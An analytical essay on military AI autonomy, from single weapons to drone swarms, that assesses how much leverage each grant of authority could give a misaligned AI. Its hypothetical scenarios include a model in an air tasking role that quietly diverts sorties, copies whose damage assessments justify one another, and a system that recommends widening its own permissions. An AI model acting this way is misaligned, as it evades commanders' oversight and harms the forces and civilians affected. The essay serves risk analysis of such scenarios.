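These factors affect leverage in different ways, so adding them up into a score would be a mistake. The number of forces and the choice of objectives determine what a system could change, and the difficulty of reversal determines whether the change lasts. The other factors mostly affect whether the system could make that change before somebody intervened. For example, a program that reaches every unit in an army has little leverage if an officer can notice its errors and undo them within the hour.

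Reversal here means regaining control of events, since much of the damage in war is permanent. A commander cannot bring back the people a missile kills, but can stop using that type of missile the same day.

### One model in two posts

Suppose a model has learned from thousands of simulated campaigns to value destroying enemy radars for its own sake. Its operators want radars destroyed only to help their aircraft cut an invader's supply route. In testing, the two aims produced the same behaviour.

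The air force first installs the model in a missile. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how such fire-and-forget weapons work. A pilot who believes a legitimate enemy radar is ahead launches the missile. It flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar it destroys might be on the roof of a school or hospital.

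The missile strikes one target, although its warhead may kill many people. It may have some choice among the radars within range, but the pilot has already decided to attack and roughly where. Its authority lasts for minutes. Its only information comes from its seeker and navigation instruments, and it has no way to request or take more authority. Other missiles may carry the same model and make the same wrong choice without communicating, so a shared fault could be very destructive.

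Detection is the only criterion on which the missile would give a misaligned model an advantage. Investigators would find it extremely hard to tell a misaligned missile from a defective one, because both leave the same wreckage. But escaping detection would help the model little, because each new missile has no more authority than the last, and the air force can stop launching them.

An exception would be a radar belonging to a neutral country with nuclear weapons. One strike on it might widen the war, and no later order could undo that. This would count as operational leverage, but the model could get it only if a pilot happened to launch within reach of such a radar, and it would have no further influence over what the two governments did next.

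The air force then has the same model draft each day's air tasking order. Suppose the order covers 300 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), and the model moves 15 of them a day from bridges and fuel depots to radars. A five per cent change looks like ordinary variation. Over the three-week campaign, the model would divert 315 sorties, more than the entire force flies in a day, to an objective that no commander chose.

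The model now affects every squadron in the theatre and the ground troops waiting for the bridges to be destroyed. It can shift the balance between objectives through thousands of small decisions about which aircraft attacks which target, although it has no formal say over those objectives and the commander's guidance still puts the supply route first. The air force renews the model's authority every day without anyone deciding to. The model can read the target lists, the intelligence behind them and the condition of the squadrons, so it can predict which requests will seem reasonable.

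It can also widen its permissions without hacking anything. One of its drafts might recommend that small changes go straight to the squadrons to save time, and months of reliable drafts would be a good reason to agree. Many officers already want to give AI more authority. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that, beyond 2030, AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of a war, and that any force which keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. These are only predictions, but a staff that believes them will be inclined to accept the recommendation.

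Having several copies of the same AI matters more at headquarters than in the missile. If one copy drafts the day's order and another assesses the damage afterwards, the assessor may report that the radars are still a threat and so justify the next day's draft. The copies can do this without a secret agreement if they have the same objective.

A careful officer could discover the pattern by comparing several weeks of orders with the commander's priorities, but it is doubtful that anyone would have the time. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in the Common Dreams opinion column *Apologies to Caligula*, American planners rushed to identify some 1,000 Iranian targets in the early hours of the 2026 war and had little opportunity to double-check the list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans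 would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, in remarks reported in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Both statements can be true even if the person making the final decision sees only individual targets and never the gradual shift in which targets are chosen.

The commander could remove the model in a minute, but the staff would need days to rebuild the next three orders. The invader would already have had three weeks to bring supplies across the bridges.

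The planning job still has limits. A single day's order would give the model very little, and the officers who review the drafts might catch the bias in the first week. The model could not use the job to put itself in charge of anything, but it could help to lose or prolong a campaign, which is enough to change the course of a conflict.

### Whether a capable system needs the military's permission

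Some people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe think it hardly matters what military authority AI is given. They argue that a hostile superintelligence would not need anyone's existing drones, because it could build its own and get people to work for it in the meantime. They also argue that military AI mostly helps drones fly straight and recognise camouflaged tanks, while the real danger lies in general systems that can do research, manipulate people and scheme over long periods. Their main uncertainty is whether developers will get enough chances to notice and correct bad behaviour, and they think military use has little effect on that.

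The best reply to the first argument is that a grant of authority lowers the capability a system needs to gain power. Redwood Research notes that an AI which had escaped human control would still have to be very capable to gain hard power over the world, because it would have to out-compete humans. A contributor to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online discussion, thinks that an AI which had taken over one country would be most exposed to foreign attack while it was building robots. A system that already allocates an air force's sorties has no need to escape. It starts with an armed force that somebody else has built, and its operators guard its computers.

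This reply works for systems that could exploit military authority to take power but could not succeed without it. It does not work for an AI so capable that it could win from nothing, since the sorties would save it some time and little else. If AI abilities grow incrementally, there should be a period when systems that need the authority exist, because misusing power is easier than acquiring it from scratch. Nobody knows whether that period would last for months or decades. Carlsmith's point about incentives also applies here: the harder takeover is in general, the more a system's starting position matters.

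The Pentagon has already used Claude, a general-purpose model, in military headquarters, so the argument that military AI is narrow is weak there, though it is reasonable for missiles.

Military use also affects how many chances people get to notice and correct bad behaviour. Evidence that a model is faulty may never reach its developer if the model is used in a classified headquarters. In wartime, almost any odd result could also have an innocent explanation, such as jamming, enemy deception or bad luck. But armed forces investigate accidents seriously and are used to looking for infiltrators. A general whose own crews died because of a program would probably withdraw it faster than a company would withdraw a popular product, though he might never hear about a program that only wasted 15 sorties a day.

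## Autonomy inside a single weapon

Terminal guidance is software that flies an attack drone through the last part of its route after a person has picked the target. Ukrainian forces use it mainly on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The radio link tends to fail near the target, when the pilot most needs it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials, describes portable Russian jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

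CSIS describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in which the pilot finds a moving truck in a magnified part of the drone's video and flips a switch to hand control to the onboard computer. One algorithm then tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the truck's outline. If the pilot locks on while the drone is outside the jammer's range, the drone can still hit the truck after losing the link. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank while the link lasts.

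Navigation is harder for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Ukraine's defence ministry says these drones locate themselves by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). A year earlier, CSIS found that operators of one such drone, the Lyutyi, still flew most of the final approach by hand.

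### Searching an area and defending a ship

A loitering munition can have a much wider choice of target. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours and hunt over a wide area. Its operator judges whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general, and cannot take into account that a particular radar is in a residential street.

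Ukraine's Hornet drone applies the same idea to vehicles. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. However, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in a September 2026 statement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that a human still makes the decision to strike. A person does decide to launch the Hornets, but if Brown's description is right, software often selects which lorry they hit.

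The Phalanx gun picks its own targets under a sailor's supervision, stays beside its operators and fires at missiles as they approach. Ukraine's new interceptor drones leave more to people. In hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*, the defence minister says the technology automates 95 per cent of an interception. The operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and orders the strike, and the interceptor does the rest. The five per cent left to the operator includes the choice of target, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much authority the machine has.

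### Hit rates, cost and scale

Guidance seems to raise hit rates a great deal, although the main figures come from interviews. CSIS reports that it raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. Some of those companies presumably sell the equipment. A drone also counts as accurate if it lands within a "reasonable radius", which usually means it hits the tank, but not necessarily the tank's weak point. CSIS adds that a guided attack takes one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this does little to confirm the hit rates because it is roughly what they imply.

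How much guidance raises the hit rate depends on the pilots' skill. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team, wrote in War on the Rocks that, by his own count, 43 per cent of its sorties hit the intended target. CSIS's interviewees put the rate for highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent. For a team like Jajcay's, guidance would less than double the hit rate. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates Jajcay's service to late 2024 and early 2025 and argues that guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

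The ministry and Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, ran a more formal test in September 2026. Seven companies each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six passed, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. The test did not compare guided drones with unguided ones, and three attempts are too few to measure a hit rate. A system with a 50 per cent hit rate would have a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one with a 75 per cent hit rate would have about an 84 per cent chance.

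Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* mentions a Russian Telegram channel that puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent. A Telegram post is weak evidence, even if its Russian author has no obvious reason to overstate the weapon's performance.

Better guidance does not stop air defences from shooting a drone down. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes research by RUSI, a British defence institute, that included interviews with Ukrainian officers. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended site, about 10 typically arrive. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, Ukraine spends roughly $200,000 to $1.2 million for each one that arrives.

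Guidance for a small drone is cheap by comparison. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module, including the camera and computer, at $50 to $100. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The numbers have grown since. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, or about 110 a day, in the three months before September 2026, and that most had AI guidance. The ministry reports a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since January but does not give the starting number. Piloted drones also remain very common. Small Wars Journal (2026) wrote in May that both sides were using thousands of FPVs every day.

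### The argument that a single weapon gives an AI little power

This argument has five premises: people fix the weapon's goal before launch, the weapon does not last long, its model cannot plan, it has few links to other systems, and the damage stays local when it goes wrong. All five are close to true of a drone that has locked on to a truck, but other weapons fit them less well.

A drone locked onto a truck has about as narrow a goal as a weapon can have, because a person has already selected the target. A drone that searches an area uses criteria learned in training, such as the appearance of a military vehicle. If its training footage showed many fuel tankers exploding, the model might learn to favour tankers over the radar vans that the commander cares about. Freezing the goal before launch would not correct this error, but it would keep the drone from developing a more ambitious goal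 in flight, and people would still choose the area it searches.

A drone's goal may also change between launches. CSIS found that makers frequently retrain their target-recognition models to keep up with Russian decoys and camouflage, so a pilot may be flying a drone with a different model from the one they trusted last week.

A short working life limits the damage a weapon can do, but some weapons last much longer than others. Scharre imagines a reusable, fully autonomous radar-hunting drone that stays in the air for 8 to 24 hours, fires several missiles and returns to base. The Fourth Law is working towards reusable drones that drop a bomb and fly home. A ship's gun may serve for decades. Even so, a longer life mostly gives a weapon more opportunities to hit the wrong thing. A weapon that starts each mission with the same software, and keeps nothing from the previous one, cannot build on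 earlier missions.

Autonomy inside a single weapon would give a misaligned AI little power, mainly because the weapon's software cannot plan. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can run on cheap chips, according to CSIS. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance among the predictable, specific tasks that need little computing power. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drone software that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Such a model cannot work out that sparing a truck today might help some cause next month.

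That could change, since larger aircraft can carry larger computers and several Ukrainian firms want drones that complete whole missions without radio contact. To fly out, find a target and return, a drone still only has to plan one mission. An army that put a general-purpose model aboard would have to re-examine this premise.

Jamming creates the demand for terminal guidance, so a drone has the most autonomy when it has the fewest connections. A misaligned drone that has lost its radio link cannot enlist people or other machines to help it. But weapons are gaining links for the rest of their flights. CSIS reports that Ukrainian authorities increasingly require drones and reconnaissance systems to feed data into shared systems such as Delta, which displays the battlefield. A misaligned drone could send Delta a false sighting but could not order anyone to act on it. Drones that divide tasks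 among themselves need more links than this, and in early 2025 Ukraine had tried them only in small experiments.

The claim that failures stay local is true of a single HARM, since it could hit the wrong object only if that object were in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active. The claim is much weaker when thousands of weapons run the same software, or when one strike is enough to start a war.

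### A thousand weapons with one fault

Scharre calls the harm that a faulty system could do before a person corrects it its "damage potential". This depends on how dangerous each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long people take to intervene. He then asks readers to add up the damage potential of every weapon of that type in operation, because identical weapons are likely to have identical flaws. Scharre gives no formula, but a rough version would be

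damage = weapons affected × engagements per weapon before someone intervenes × harm per engagement.

Suppose a fault makes a drone attack the wrong object in one in 20 engagements, and each wrong attack kills two people. The table shows the average result in four situations.

| Situation | Engagements before anyone intervenes | Wrong attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One single-use munition | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
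| 1,000 munitions, launched evenly over 24 hours; staff stop the launches after two hours | 83 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 munitions, all in the air at once and impossible to recall | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 reusable drones out of contact, with four missiles each | 4,000 | 200 | 400 |

The fault is the same in every case. Deaths rise so steeply because more attacks happen before anybody can act. People make mistakes too, but Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake.

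A shared fault may also have no effect until some condition triggers it in every weapon at once. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down as they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the problem, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Learned models can fail in less obvious ways. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that such errors can be hard to detect. An army that moved all its drones to a new theatre would expose them to the same unfamiliar terrain at about the same time.

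Automated weapons have already made repeated errors in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and destroyed it, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a missile and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The cases show that a military can lose a second aircraft to the same kind of mistake before it has dealt with the first, although their details differed and they are not an example of one bug recurring. The Patriots had crews, but the crews did not prevent either loss. The Patriot system gained nothing from the three deaths, which had no visible effect on the course of the invasion.

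The more software Ukraine's drones share, the more this danger applies to them. They appear to share little. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) quotes the defence ministry's count of more than 200 companies making AI drones, and reports that the armed forces use over 70 AI and machine-vision systems to strike targets. A fault in one system would leave most of the others working.

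The software probably varies less than the number of companies suggests, however. Dozens of manufacturers use The Fourth Law's module, according to CSIS, and engineers across the industry rely on open-source vision software. Companies may also share training data. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Avengers AI Labs platform now gives British companies access to Ukrainian battlefield data for developing AI drones. If many companies trained on the same mislabelled images, their models could make the same mistake even if each company wrote its own.

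Large numbers also make some faults easier to find. If a bad update lowered the hit rate from 75 to 70 per cent, about 300 recorded flights would usually be enough to tell the drop from chance. At 110 Hornets a day, Ukraine would have that many in three days. This assumes that somebody sees the results of strikes far behind the front and can rule out a change in weather or jamming, and both are difficult. An air force that fires 50 expensive missiles a year could not detect such a drop.

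Counting hits would not reveal hidden behaviour, which the model shows only under some rare condition. A drone might perform perfectly until the date of a major offensive, then steer a few metres to the left of every target. A thousand copies with the same trigger would all do this together, without any planning or communication between them.

Software inside weapons can sometimes provide operational leverage, because a fleet-wide failure on the first morning of an offensive could lose a battle and perhaps change a campaign. Whether the effect lasted would depend on how quickly the army recovered. Pilots could go back to flying by hand, as long as the army still had pilots with that skill. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying takes many hours of practice. An army that had trained most of its pilots only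 to use the autonomous features would recover slowly.

It is hard to see how a small vision model would develop such a plan by itself, but an enemy might plant the behaviour, or a misaligned AI that helped to write, train or update the guidance software might do so. That AI's power would come from its job at the software company, where it could repeatedly change the behaviour of every drone that received an update. None of the drones would have that authority. This objection is a good reason to control who and what can alter weapon software, and to fly drones with several unrelated guidance systems in any important attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the model aboard each drone is powerful.

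### Cheap weapons and mass killing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for restrictions on autonomous weapons, argues that small drones designed to kill people could become weapons of mass destruction. By this it means weapons that let one person kill a great many people without an army or much other organisation. With guns and tanks, the number of deaths rises roughly with the number of people fighting, but small autonomous drones would remove this limit. FLI supposes that factories could eventually make them for about $100 each, and estimates that killing 100,000 people would cost about $40 million, allowing for failures and delivery, whereas developing nuclear weapons costs billions. FLI also expects governments to use such drones more readily than nuclear weapons, because drones leave buildings standing and can single out particular groups of people.

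The $100 figure looks low today, since a guidance module alone costs $50 to $100. FLI assumes that half the drones would succeed, which is below the 70 to 80 per cent that CSIS's interviewees reported for guided strikes but far above the success rate of Ukrainian attacks on well-defended sites. A city without defences against drones would be much more exposed than a Russian airfield.

Kyle Bogosian, who once served in a field artillery unit, opposed the campaign for a ban as it gathered support in 2017. In the discussion of his essay, he answered the point about cost by noting that a bullet already kills for about 25 cents. Another participant replied that the main cost is the labour of the person who fires the bullet. This reply seems right, and the same point is central to FLI's case.

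A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would be free of the restraint that Forethought describes in its account of coups. The model inside each drone would gain no power, because it would only recognise a person and fly at them. It would not control when its owner opened the container or whom the owner wanted dead. An AI system with permission to launch the whole stock would have much more power, but that permission is command-level authority, because it covers the use of force across many weapons at once. FLI's argument is therefore consistent with the claim that command matters more. It also implies that cheap weapons make mistakes in assigning command authority more dangerous, because a system with launch authority might need very few human helpers.

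Bogosian doubts that a hostile AI could easily take over a fleet like this. He thinks a machine good enough to replace soldiers would be as suspicious of strange orders as they are. That may be some protection against hackers, but it assumes that the machine's goals match its commanders'. He also notes that military equipment is generally harder to break into than civilian equipment, which is a fair point about outsiders but doesn't apply to an AI that the armed forces have installed themselves.

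### Clashes between opposing weapons

Autonomous weapons on two sides could also escalate a small incident. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a drone on border patrol that misclassifies warning shots as an attack, and then fires back or recommends doing so. If the other side's guns are also autonomous, they could detect the incoming fire, shoot down the drone and attack its launch site. This could happen before an officer on either side had worked out who fired first.

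Scharre considers reusable drones riskier than single-use munitions in a crisis. Commanders launch a single-use munition such as the Harpy only to destroy a target, but they can send a fully autonomous armed drone on patrol in peacetime. In doing so, they may let the drone decide whether to start the fighting. Scharre thinks commanders could be tempted to send drones out in tense periods because drones put no crew at risk and can react quickly.

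FLI also points out that each side wants weapons whose behaviour it can predict, but that an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Armed forces will therefore want weapons that surprise the enemy, and two such weapons may interact in ways that nobody expected. Neither side can test for this in advance, because the test would require the other side's current software.

Bogosian expects the opposite effect in some crises, because governments can pay compensation for a destroyed drone and the public is less likely to demand revenge for one than for dead soldiers. He also thinks armed forces will replace people only with machines that are at least as good at avoiding errors. The first argument is better. Losing machines does leave diplomats more room, as long as the exchange of fire ends before it kills anyone. The second depends on governments being more patient than they have been, given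 that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

Nobody knows which effect would be larger. If the clash did spread, it could change the course of a conflict in a way that no operator could reverse, which is half of what operational leverage requires. A model that had learned to value engagements for their own sake might open fire in every doubtful encounter, and one of those encounters could start a war. That might be enough for a misaligned system that only wanted fighting. The drone would be a poor tool for almost any other aim because, like the missile that hits a neutral country's radar, it could start a war but not control the war's course. The system would also have to wait for a doubtful encounter, and how often one occurred would depend on the headquarters that sent armed drones on patrol.

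## Autonomy over groups of drones

Under mission-level autonomy, people set a task and its boundaries for a group of drones, and software decides which drone does each part of the task, when, and by which route. For example, a headquarters might send ten drones to find rocket launchers in one valley before dark.

Many drones can fly at once without mission-level autonomy. Ten pilots attacking the same trench with ten drones divide the work by talking to each other. In a drone light show, hundreds of aircraft move together, but each follows a path a designer wrote beforehand. A rough test is to remove one drone. The pilots would have to rearrange their attack themselves, and the light show would have a gap. Under mission-level autonomy, the remaining drones would take over the missing drone's work without new instructions.

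People use the word "swarm" for all three. Strictly, it implies that the machines coordinate over a shared network, as DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) points out. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, reserved the word for strikes that software coordinates without an operator's involvement. He told Janes earlier in the war that Russia could launch many drones but could not yet swarm in this sense. Few of the systems described below would meet his definition, because a person usually authorises the strike.

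### How drones divide tasks among themselves

One computer could assign every job, but the group would stop working if it lost that computer or the radio link to it. Engineers therefore often let the drones settle the matter by auction. A widely used method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, which runs on every drone at once:

1. The drone's computer works out how many points each task would add to its plan. That number is its bid.
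2. It picks the task with its highest bid, as long as no other drone is known to have bid more. It then recalculates its bids for the remaining tasks, given the one it already has, and picks again until it reaches a set limit. The resulting list is its bundle.
3. Drones within radio range exchange their records of the best bid for each task and who made it. The highest bid wins.
4. A drone that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added later, because those later bids assumed that it would also be doing the lost one. It then returns to the first step.

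The auction ends when the records stop changing. Suppose three drones are spread along a straight road and fly one kilometre a minute. Their operator wants them to photograph a bridge, watch a crossroads and follow a vehicle that has stopped. Each task is worth 20 points, minus one for every minute before a drone arrives. These are the opening bids:

| | Bridge (at 2 km) | Crossroads (at 6 km) | Vehicle (at 12 km) |
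|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A (at 0 km) | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Drone B (at 5 km) | 17 | 19 | 13 |
| Drone C (at 10 km) | 12 | 16 | 18 |

Each drone may hold two tasks. Drone A picks the bridge and then bids 14 for the crossroads, which it would reach after six minutes. Drone B picks the crossroads and bids only 15 for the bridge, because it would now have to turn back. Drone C picks the vehicle and bids 12 for the crossroads. When the drones compare records, A wins the bridge by 18 to 15, B wins the crossroads with 19, and C keeps the vehicle. No drone can win a second task, so the auction ends.

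Suppose ground fire destroys B before any of the drones moves. A and C stop receiving its messages, and a timeout rule reopens bidding for the crossroads. A's bid of 14 beats C's 12, so A takes over the crossroads without any action by the operator. It will photograph the bridge first and reach the crossroads five minutes later than B would have.

CBBA always reaches a conflict-free assignment, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), but it treats tasks as independent. In its basic form, it cannot represent the requirement that one drone jam a radar before another flies past. It also depends on radio contact between drones. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) questions whether consensus methods suit drones that are often out of contact. If jamming splits a group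 in two, both halves may send a drone to the same target, or keep waiting for a drone that no longer exists.

The algorithm also does not verify bids. If a fault made drone C bid 20 for the crossroads, C would win it, and the other two would stay away even if C never went there. The others could catch this by checking C's bid against its position, but only if they were programmed to. Exchanging records determines which drone goes to a target, but does not confirm that the target is real. If one drone misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier and adds it to the shared list, the rest will bid for it.

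### What groups of drones have done so far

The Ukrainian company Swarmer has the longest combat record. Swarmer says its software has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many missions involved several drones working together. The company also told Kabachynskyi, a writer for the Ukrainian outlet United24, that some deployments used more than ten drones and that it is aiming for 100. A typical deployment has used one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, with a crew of three people, so the software has not yet reduced the number of people needed by much.

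American tests have involved larger groups but fewer live weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET from 2017 to 2021, which aimed to have up to 250 small air and ground robots support infantry in a city. In its final trial, according to the contractor Raytheon, one operator directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. The operator chose tactics such as surrounding a building, and the software assigned vehicles to carry them out. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cites a 2007 study's prediction that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, however good their autonomy. The OFFSET trial suggests that this prediction was wrong, at least for trials without enemy fire.

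The U.S. Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are jet-powered drones that are supposed to accompany crewed fighters. Early plans assumed two for each fighter. The pilot would give them jobs, such as searching ahead or carrying extra missiles, and the software would do the flying. The Air Force wants the same mission software to be usable on different manufacturers' aircraft, which would make upgrades easier but also spread any fault in the software.

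In January 2026 American troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, attacked a column of inflatable tanks with four small drones, some carrying explosives, in what officials called the first such strike by a swarm on American soil. DefenseScoop reports that one drone led the other three, and that an official would not say whether the test used AI. According to Army Recognition, the operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. Neither account describes the software assigning drones to tanks. If the operator did the assigning, the test showed strong autonomy in the four individual weapons but little at the level of the mission.

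The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project with more demanding requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) lists them: at least four drones from different makers, software that assigns their roles, and no central controller whose loss would stop the group. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026) names the firms invited to a demonstration that June. Lockheed Martin says its software succeeded there in both attack and defence, but this is a vendor's account of its own product.

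Another Pentagon contest offers up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written wishes into tasks for autonomous vehicles "at the fleet level" (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the U.S. command for Africa is testing Curtain Call, a defensive group of drones that forms a wall in front of incoming drones after a person decides to engage.

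| System | Group size | What people set | What the software chose | Who authorised force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, in combat | Usually 3, reportedly over 10 | Target zone | Division of tasks and timing of each bomber | Operator, who can also abort |
| OFFSET, final trial | 130 real, 30 simulated | Tactic and place | Which vehicles went, and their routes | Nobody, as there were no live weapons |
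| Collaborative combat aircraft, planned | About 2 per fighter | Job for each aircraft | Flight path and manoeuvres | A person, under Air Force policy |
| Camp Blanding test | 4 | Objectives | Navigation, formation, final approach | Operator |
| Swarm Forge, required | At least 4 | Mission | Roles and coordination | People, through "meaningful human command" |
| Orchestrator, required | A fleet | Effects, limits, timing, priorities | Tasks for each vehicle | A person, as "ethical decision maker" |
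| Curtain Call, in tests | Several | Decision to engage | Position of the barrier | Operator |

People kept the decision to use force in the systems that have flown. The descriptions of the two required systems give people that decision only in general terms, which could mean approving every strike or approving one mission that includes 50 strikes.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), dated 21 April, says that the general in charge of American forces in Central and South America had "directed the establishment" of an Autonomous Warfare Command, and describes what it will do "once fully established". The command was to use crewless systems against threats such as drug cartels and in response to natural disasters. News reports that month went further than the announcement and said that the United States had created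 the command.

A separate and much larger organisation followed. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star command for all the services (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander and sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a first working capability (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation in law. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president can create it under existing law, though its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

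The new command would be a headquarters of people who buy, organise and use drones. Despite its name, it would give no machine authority over forces. It matters here because it could bring scale and uniformity. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion in the 2027 budget for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Congress may well approve less.

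### The leverage of a group

Suppose the model that learned to value destroying radars for its own sake now controls ten drones over a valley, with orders to watch three crossroads and report any radar they see. The model could assign too many drones to the radar search, leaving one crossroads unwatched for an hour while a supply convoy gets through. A missile with the same fault could only pick the wrong radar, but a model controlling a group of drones can also neglect their other tasks. Each assignment would look sensible by itself, since drones change jobs all the time.

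A misaligned system would therefore gain mainly coordination, along with some choice of means. It would also see through ten cameras instead of one. But people chose the valley, and the batteries last a few hours at most. The next morning, the headquarters can send the group elsewhere or leave it on the ground. If a hundred groups ran the same software, the damage could be serious, but so many unwatched crossroads would be easier to notice than one.

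Some of these limits are firmer than others. A drone with an empty battery comes down whatever its software does, and a group with six warheads can make at most six attacks. But if the program that assigns the tasks also enforces a boundary on a digital map, a misaligned program could ignore that boundary. A separate flight controller that turns the drone back at the edge would be much safer, provided the mission software cannot change the controller's settings.

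Armed forces have practical reasons to loosen each of these limits. One operator cannot closely direct 100 drones, and people who refuel and rearm them are exposed to attack.

The simplest change would be to give the drones an open-ended mission. An order such as "keep this road closed" can continue for weeks, unlike "photograph this bridge by noon", and it leaves the software to decide what closing the road requires. Such an order needs no new technology, and a commander might give one just to avoid writing a new order every day.

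Self-tasking means that the software adds tasks to its own list. CBBA needs a list of tasks but works the same whether a person or a drone wrote it. In a British exercise in June 2026, drones picked out targets in woodland by themselves, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Swarm Forge is also seeking systems that can adjust, during a mission, how confident they must be before classifying an object. With a lower threshold, the software would classify more objects as targets, so software that set its own threshold would partly determine how many tasks it had.

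A group of drones would be able to operate for longer if it could be resupplied without people. GovConWire's *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels* describes a contest for crewless boats with a range of at least 200 nautical miles, each carrying two or more drones that can strike and then report the damage. National Law Review reports that the U.S. Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous supply boats by fiscal year 2028. People would still load these vessels in port and could refuse to do so, but a group would be much harder to stop if machines also ran the depot.

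Each of these changes would have little effect alone. A group of drones that invents its own tasks still has to land when its batteries run out, and unlimited battery power would only let a group with a fixed list of tasks keep repeating them. All of the changes together would produce a standing force that chooses its own work, although still a small one limited to a single area.

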